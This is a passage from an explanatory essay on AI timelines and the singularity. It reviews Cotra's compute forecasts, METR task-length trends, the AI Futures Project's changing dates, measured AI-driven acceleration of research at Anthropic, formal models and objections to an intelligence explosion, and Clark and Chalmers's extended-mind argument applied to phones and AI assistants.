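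Yudkowsky thought the brain was the wrong basis for a forecast. He expected somebody to discover a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of effort could have produced an airplane in 1900 but modest effort could in 1920. By 2026 nobody had found such a method, and AI had improved mainly through more computing and better ways of using it, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. He had argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first.

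The mistake was in the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less computing in 2019, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not aim directly at a system nobody had built, and she admitted that she had done "very little research" on this. Alexander points out that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. At the frontier, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year.

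According to Alexander, Cotra's assumptions implied that computing and algorithms combined would improve by a factor of 3.6 a year, while the measured factor was 10.7. The gap between GPT-3 and the anchor worked through above is a factor of about 10^11, which takes twenty years to close at the slower rate and less than eleven at the faster one, so the date moves from 2040 to about 2031. Cotra's own date was later because her model has spending growth eventually slow. In 2025, John Crox repeated the calculation with Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, and the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

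This failure was useful because anyone could correct it. It also shows that giving a wide range of dates does little to protect a forecast from error. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated growth rates as fixed numbers instead of uncertain ones.

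### Far less training than the anchors required

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on 4 December 2026 that test the requirement itself. ITHome's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* quotes him as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took far fewer.

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, one operation in 2026 achieves as much as about 730 did in 2020. A training run of 10^26 operations would then equal about 7 × 10^28 in Cotra's units, less than a millionth of her central requirement. Her hardware forecast, by contrast, was generous, since her assumptions would have allowed a run of 7 × 10^26 operations in 2026.

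Cotra's defenders can argue that these models do not contradict the requirement because they have not yet transformed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. With growth of 10.7 times a year, developers starting from 7 × 10^28 would reach the middle anchor in about 2032. But if AI takes over AI research in 2027, that anchor will prove tens of thousands of times too high. The lifetime anchor, which Cotra weighted at only 5%, now looks closest. A run of 10^26 operations is about a hundred times what a brain performs while growing up.

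Kaplan's other figures help explain the gap. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, predict text equally well, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores 137, below o1. Because reinforcement learning can add so much capability, the size of a training run has become a poor measure of what the finished system can do, and forecasters have looked for a more direct one.

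### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, times skilled people as they complete a set of mostly programming tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A result of twelve hours means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person twelve hours, however long the model takes.

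Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Task length doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6.

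Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found a similar change, from a historical doubling time of 210 days to about 135 in 2025. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the two rates give these dates:

| Length of task at 50% success | Doubling every 135 days | Doubling every 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | July 2027 | April 2028 |
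| One working year (2,000 hours) | November 2028 | May 2030 |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show where it would fail. At the faster rate, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than sixteen months. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

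No one knows which task length corresponds to human-level AI, either. A programmer who can finish a month's work unaided can probably finish a year's by dividing it up. An AI with a one-month horizon might likewise be able to do nearly everything, or it might still lack the judgment to decide which work is worth doing.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. In April 2025 the group published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent, all in 2027. The authors' own forecasts were somewhat later even then, although readers often took the title as the group's prediction. Those forecasts have since moved both earlier and later.

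The dates refer to four different events, so comparing them requires knowing how each is defined. A superhuman coder is an AI that makes a leading company as productive as if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked thirty times as fast and had thirty copies each. An automated coder is a lower standard, met when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, and is the closest of the four to human-level AI in the ordinary sense.

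| Forecast made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 in the model; 2030 for Eli Lifland, a co-author |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | About 2032 in the new model |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 for Kokotajlo |
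| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, for all the authors |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the model behind the later rows. The model first extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will automate programming, allowing for slower growth in computing and for the help AI gives its developers. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best humans at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. Finally, it simulates what AI researchers would do next.

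The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the first trend. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the authors expect the curve to steepen eventually. With that assumption, Kokotajlo's settings gave an automated coder in 2029. With a plain exponential instead, they gave 2034, or 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months.

The delay in December 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model, not from disappointing AI progress. The earlier version ignored that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and a bug exaggerated how much partly capable AI would speed up progress. Fixing these faults accounted for about two of the five years. Three other factors added about a year each: slower expected growth in computing and staff, the limited supply of computing for experiments, and revised estimates of the trend.

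By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's forecast had moved back by more than a year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly but no longer relied on task length alone. They were unsure whether any finite task length corresponds to an automated coder, so they added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

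The largest change followed an investigation by METR inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then.

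The authors then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending recent gains in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending the amount of research that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. In the simulations that reached the 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, the median arrival date was February 2027.

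The agreement among these results is less impressive than it appears, because most of them rely on recent data from one company, including the impressions of its own staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and that publicly released models alone do not clearly show an acceleration. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he considers earlier dates justified but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. The forecasters wrote that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although they urge companies to do so.

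### What AI could do by December 2026

The new dates rest on recent research results as well as trend lines. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Claude Fable 5.2, released the same month, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

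OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* links such results to models' basic skill at predicting text. On the company's main test, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a conversation, while GPT-4 scored 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. OpenAI's models now score below 0.8, and the company describes their abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity as transformative.

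AI is less advanced at physical work, but it can now do some. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Fable 5.2 can direct robots to solve a puzzle cube or unscrew a bottle cap without specific training for those tasks. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most AI systems built to control robots. AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

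The same systems still fail at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization sets for employees. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which fairly describes a system that can solve research problems but can't do a research assistant's job.

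### Forecasts from laboratories and forecasting groups

Several laboratory leaders now give dates before 2030. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. His standard for AGI is the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing whether an AI that knows only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity.

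His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do the intellectual tasks people typically can. In November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. This is close to the even odds he has given human-level AI by 2028 since 2001.

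Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for committing to a date but argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

Groups that don't sell AI have also brought their forecasts forward. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). In December 2025, before most of this year's advances, a forecast combining questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold already put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

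These dates fall within a few years of one another, but they are for different events. Legg gives 65% and the AI Futures Project gives 35–65% for the period before 2028, but the AI Futures Project's estimate is for an AI that outperforms the best expert in almost every field.

### Arguments for a slower pace

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technologist and author Ramez Naam makes the best-documented case that these forecasts are too early. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on their own staff's use of AI. On real research work, AI completed much shorter tasks than METR's results suggest. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts required. Naam attributes the difference to the tests, which favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

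If real tasks are ten times shorter but grow at the same rate, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or about fifteen months at the faster rate. If they grow more slowly, the delay could be decades. The evidence for slower growth covers four months at one company. Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, has not published comparable data.

Some of METR's results also favor the slower view. In July 2026 it compared how much people and AI agents must spend to achieve the same improvement in training a small language model. People needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best AI agents were cheaper only up to a budget of about $3,300, after which they produced no more good ideas. Two of the six models made no real progress. Repeating the test with models released since then would be one of the more useful checks on a forecast of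 automated research in 2027.

Limits on computing power are a reason to expect AI progress to slow later. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Chipmakers were already making almost 100 million graphics chips a year and could switch factories over to AI, which they cannot do a second time. Even if chip prices keep falling at their recent rate, another thousandfold increase over the next four years or so would require well over a hundred times today's spending, or tens of trillions of dollars a year. So if AI has not taken over much of its own development by about 2030, progress will probably slow, and human-level AI could then easily be delayed until 2040 or beyond.

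Earlier signs of a slowdown have not lasted, however. In 2025 OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 disappointed its users, and GPT-5 took less text-prediction training than the model before it. Headlines declared the end of progress through scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued instead that companies were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models, and that explanation has held up better.

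In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecast, and quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, who called the original scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Kokotajlo thought at the time that a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. Ten months later, METR's investigation at Anthropic pointed to an acceleration. Kokotajlo's group calculated from METR's estimate that the AI-driven part of the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

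### Why 2040 is now a late date

Cotra's report gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI, but by 2022 her own median was 2040. Alexander now says that informed estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come mostly from people who think current methods will fail.

In 2020, a forecaster who chose 2040 had to explain how AI would improve so much in twenty years, but anyone choosing that date now has to explain what would hold back systems that already prove famous theorems for another thirteen. Naam's untidy tasks and a shortage of computing power could together delay them that long. Forecast dates have also moved both earlier and later before. At the end of 2025, Lifland's median for an important milestone was mid-2032, but he still gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

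If human-level AI arrives in 2028, a singularity in 2040 would come twelve years later, which is slow for an intelligence explosion but fast for the spread of a new technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander notes that personal computers took about twenty years to reach most of the jobs they were useful for. He suggests ten years for AI, perhaps less if AI helps people adopt it. On that estimate, a technology invented in the late 2020s would finish changing most people's work by roughly 2040. Whether people could still follow the pace of change by then depends on how far AI can speed up its own improvement.

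## Whether human-level AI would set off runaway progress

Human-level AI would lead to a singularity only if it made further progress much faster. Philosophers have argued that it would, economists have worked out how strong this feedback must be, and in 2026 METR measured part of that feedback inside an AI company.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 can be set out in four steps:

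1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

The first step is a definition, and few people would dispute the second. But the last step doesn't follow from the first three. If the machine needed ten years to design a successor that was 1% better, the first three steps would all hold without any runaway progress.

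The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He writes "AI" for a system of at least human level and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
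3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if no war, shortage of resources or decision to stop gets in the way. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of will or active prevention.

He supports the second premise by arguing that developers can usually improve a method that works. That holds for machine learning but may not hold for brain emulation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

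The argument depends most on its third premise. This premise assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were instead half the one before, intelligence would level off only about 21% above where it started. Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This suggests that design ability rises steeply within the human range, but not that it keeps rising steeply beyond that range.

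Chalmers also shows that the argument does not depend on general intelligence. Programming ability would be enough if each AI could build a better programmer than itself, so an AI that fails at ordinary office work could still start the process. The consequences would depend on how closely programming ability is tied to other abilities, such as doing science or waging war.

Even if every premise is true, the argument does not establish a date near 2040. Chalmers takes "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. If human-level AI arrived in 2028 and the next two steps took twenty years each, superintelligence would arrive in 2068.

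### A model that can explode or fizzle

Suppose that AI has taken over AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Whenever software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Let h be the factor by which the required work grows from one doubling to the next. If the first doubling takes a time T, the nth takes

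T × (h/2)^(n−1).

The table starts with a doubling that takes twelve months and compares two values of h.

| Doubling | Time taken, h = 1.5 | Total so far | Time taken, h = 2.5 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 1 year | 12 months | 1 year |
| 2nd | 9 months | 1.8 years | 15 months | 2.3 years |
| 3rd | 7 months | 2.3 years | 19 months | 3.8 years |
| 5th | 4 months | 3.1 years | 29 months | 8.2 years |
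| 10th | 4 weeks | 3.8 years | 89 months | 33 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With h at 1.5, they take just under four years, and the formula reaches infinity at four years. With h at 2.5, they take 33 years, and progress keeps slowing down. The dividing line is h = 2, where the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty.

Economists usually write the model in continuous form:

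dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and c is a constant. A λ below 1 means researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and the larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. With λ = 1, r is about 1.7 and 0.76 in the two cases in the table.

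The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of this feedback. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since ideas get harder to find in both columns of the table and progress still explodes in one.

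Forecasters can estimate r from past progress. If software efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Algorithms at the frontier became about three times as efficient each year, so r is above 1 if effort grew less than threefold a year. Measured by the world's supply of AI computing, effort has grown more than fourfold a year since 2022, which would put r at about 0.75. But the number of researchers almost certainly grew less than threefold a year, and using that measure would put r above 1. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore depends on whether ideas or computing power limited progress.

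### Scarce computing and steps that stay slow

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45.

If the computing stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. This changes the outcome in the table. With h at 1.5, each doubling takes about 2% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take eleven years instead of less than four. Better algorithms may reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would restore some of the lost speed.

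Tasks that AI cannot do impose a different limit. If a project takes 100 hours and people must do 10 of them, even infinitely fast AI makes the project only ten times faster. In a model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, one essential task that nobody can automate is enough to prevent explosive growth. In a review for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson replies that companies might reorganize their work to avoid such a task, and that growth could still rise sharply for a time.

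Software development already shows something like this. In a 2026 study described by MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads also did not rise to match. Another part of the work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build, apparently limited the gain. An AI company may lose less of the gain, because much of its research code runs experiments and doesn't have to become a product.

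Physical production is slower still, because faster designers do not get a chip factory built faster, at least until robots can do the building too. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the explosion, which Chalmers quotes, instead assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own time. Once AI does the designing, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all of them fit into four years.

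### Walsh's six objections

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. But he gave six reasons for doubting that its intelligence would then increase at a runaway pace.

The "fast thinking dog" argument is that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good answer to predictions based on chip speeds alone, but it is weaker against AI that already matches a human researcher. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, estimates that today's AI works at about ten times human speed. Since it also works through nights and weekends, an automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person.

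In his "anthropocentric" argument, Walsh says that human intelligence is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches upward, and that there is no reason a runaway should begin at that point. But people currently do the AI research, so an AI that matches them at that job adds to the workforce, even if it doesn't match them at anything else. Walsh objects that this reasoning assumes people are clever enough to build an AI that can start the process. Whether they are was an open question in 2016, and it is less open now that AI does a share of AI research.

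Walsh considers "meta-intelligence" one of his strongest arguments. Improving how one learns is a different ability from doing a task well, and people find it much harder. Deep learning had made computers better at recognizing speech, but it had not improved deep learning itself, because human researchers had to work out every advance in the method. That was true of the systems he described, but later systems write code and run experiments on learning algorithms. The argument now applies mainly to the most original parts of research.

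The "diminishing returns" argument has held up better. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, a system can improve itself forever without passing a fixed level. Walsh also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make progress. Whether progress would run away depends on whether AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the problems (the comparison between λ and β), not on how capable AI has already become.

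In his "limits of intelligence" argument, Walsh suggests that physics or complexity may limit what any mind can do. He acknowledges that nothing shows whether this limit is near the human level or far above it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to an upper limit. A limit far above the human level would eventually end runaway progress but would not prevent it from starting.

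The "computational complexity" argument is that some problems grow harder so quickly that even exponential improvement cannot keep up, and that no computer can solve others. Human researchers face the same barriers and still make progress, usually by finding approximate answers. Walsh grants that much of AI works this way, but points out that approximations have limits too. An AI could therefore be far better than people at research and still be unable to forecast an economy or break every code.

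### What Anthropic's figures measure

AI writes most of Anthropic's code, according to the company's own figures. *Is This the Singularity?*, by tellingthefuture, reports that the company's models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. By September, they wrote over 90% of code contributions, according to the company's October securities filing. These figures don't distinguish routine code from crucial code, and engineers still direct and review the work.

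The other figure is 26%, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led in August under human supervision. Anthropic estimated it using ratings from its own models, which belong to the same family as the system they rated. The figure also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

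METR measured speed more directly and estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They compared how quickly the models' scores on a combined capability index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

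That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

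Employees reported far larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. These answers came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. But they need not contradict a doubling of the overall pace. In Greenblatt's formula, if computing stays fixed, making labor 12 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 3.9, and a doubling requires labor to be only 3.5 times as productive.

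METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models was not the cause. Tadepalli points instead to the computing used for experiments. Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand it as AI made researchers more productive, and he calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. Supporters of METR's figure could reply that Anthropic expanded its computing because AI had made it more useful, so AI deserves some credit for the progress that the extra computing produced. Either way, if each round of AI improvement requires more chips, the company's supply of chips limits how fast progress can go.

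Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

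The acceleration nevertheless surprised people who study it closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and that Greenblatt had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

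These results are some evidence for a fast loop, since AI assistance has probably sped up research noticeably. But they do not show that r is above 1, because AI can double the pace once, as a better tool would, without each gain producing a larger one. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

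### From faster research to explosive economic growth

Davidson's review for Open Philanthropy examines whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. At that rate, output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3%.

His argument starts from the feedback loop behind Roodman's model of world history. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, because families began having fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. If AI could replace human workers, companies could turn output into more labor by building more AI systems, and the loop would start again. Standard growth models then typically predict explosive growth, even when they assume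 that ideas keep getting harder to find.

Economists have mostly not expected runaway progress. In the survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey did not ask about advanced AI, and the experts were shown growth figures only for the twentieth century, which show no acceleration.

The lack of early signs is a better objection. Manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution showed up in national output, so explosive growth from AI should also appear in some sector first. William Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests showed no movement toward explosive growth, and the other two implied that it would come around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040. FAI's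 *kurzweilomics revisited* finds that American growth from 2002 to 2024 also stayed on trend, exceeding 3.5% only in 2004 (during the housing boom) and 2021 (after the pandemic recession). Both datasets end before the rapid advances of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what those advances will do.

Davidson also lists possible bottlenecks, including regulation, the transport of materials, experiments that take a fixed time, and people's slowness to adapt. He replies that the rewards for removing them would be huge and that one country could go ahead alone. Some large economies have already grown by 10% a year, although they were catching up with richer ones. He puts the chance that such a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half.

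He put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. This combined a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. An appendix puts the overall chance at about 30% instead. His estimate for AI arriving in time now looks much too low. Raising it to 90% and leaving the other at one in three gives an overall chance of 30%, so most of the remaining doubt is about how AI would affect the economy once it exists.

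### How long the delay might be

Those who expect a fast loop think the delay would be short. Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation, AI that fully develops its own successors is less than a year away. Patel expects algorithms to improve radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers, because in AI research, as in mathematics, developers can check the answers and let AI practice thousands of times. AI improved very quickly in mathematics under those conditions. But checking an idea for training a large model can require an expensive experiment, while checking a proof needs little computing.

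In the slow camp, Walsh expects no runaway, and Ramez Naam argues that each further gain will need exponentially more computing and money. Kurzweil falls between the fast and slow camps because he predicts fifteen years between human-level AI and the singularity.

In the simple model, these disagreements make a large difference to what happens by 2040. Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2028 and the first doubling takes a year. If h is 1.5, software becomes a thousand times as efficient by late 2031, or by about 2039 if computing limits research. If h is 2.5, it takes until 2061. Even a thousandfold gain might fall short of a singularity, since nobody knows how much more capable it would make the AI.

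Smith doubts that an intelligence explosion would be easy to tell apart from current progress. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 it was solving problems that no human mathematician could, yet few people call those three years an intelligence explosion. If a singularity only requires change too fast for people to follow, the present rate of progress might be enough.

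## The argument that people have already merged with their devices

The merger claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Its weakest form holds that phones and computers are already parts of their owners' minds, so it requires no new technology. The best argument for this view predates the smartphone.

### Otto's notebook

Twelve years before his paper on the singularity, David Chalmers and fellow philosopher Andy Clark wrote *The Extended Mind* (1998), an article about where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. It starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape in their imagination, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often turn it on the screen just to find out whether it would fit.

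If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the button does, most people would say the implant was part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull, since it does the same job. They generalize this into the parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

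Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, and that his belief was in the notebook. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even if his brain had been exactly the same.

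A natural objection is that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, and learned the address itself when he looked. Clark replies in *Memento's Revenge* that one could equally say Inga believed only that her memory contained the address. Nobody describes her that way because she uses her memory without having any beliefs about it, and Otto uses his notebook just as automatically.

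This answer works only for someone who depends on an object as completely as Otto does. Clark and Chalmers list four features of his case:

1. When the notebook might help, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He accepts what he reads without checking it.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

They were unsure whether the fourth was necessary, and Clark's later version leaves it out.

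### Testing a phone and an AI assistant

A phone stores its owner's records and gives access to other people's. The owner's records are the better candidate for being part of the owner's mind.

| Condition | Contacts and appointments saved on a phone | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted whenever relevant | Yes, for many owners | Only for heavy users |
| Easy to reach | Yes, unless the battery is flat | Yes, but the same question may get different answers |
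| Trusted without checking | Usually | Often, but unwisely |
| Accepted in the past | Yes, if the owner saved them | No, since most answers are new to the user |

Clark and Chalmers thought that some files on a person's computer might qualify but that the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions. Clark later ruled out Google on a mobile phone because people do not trust search results as they trust their own memory.

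AI assistants have the same problem with trust. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note that language models tend to give confidence ratings of 80–100% whether or not their answers are right. A sensible user therefore checks the answers, which means consulting the assistant as an outside source rather than relying on it as an extension of the mind.

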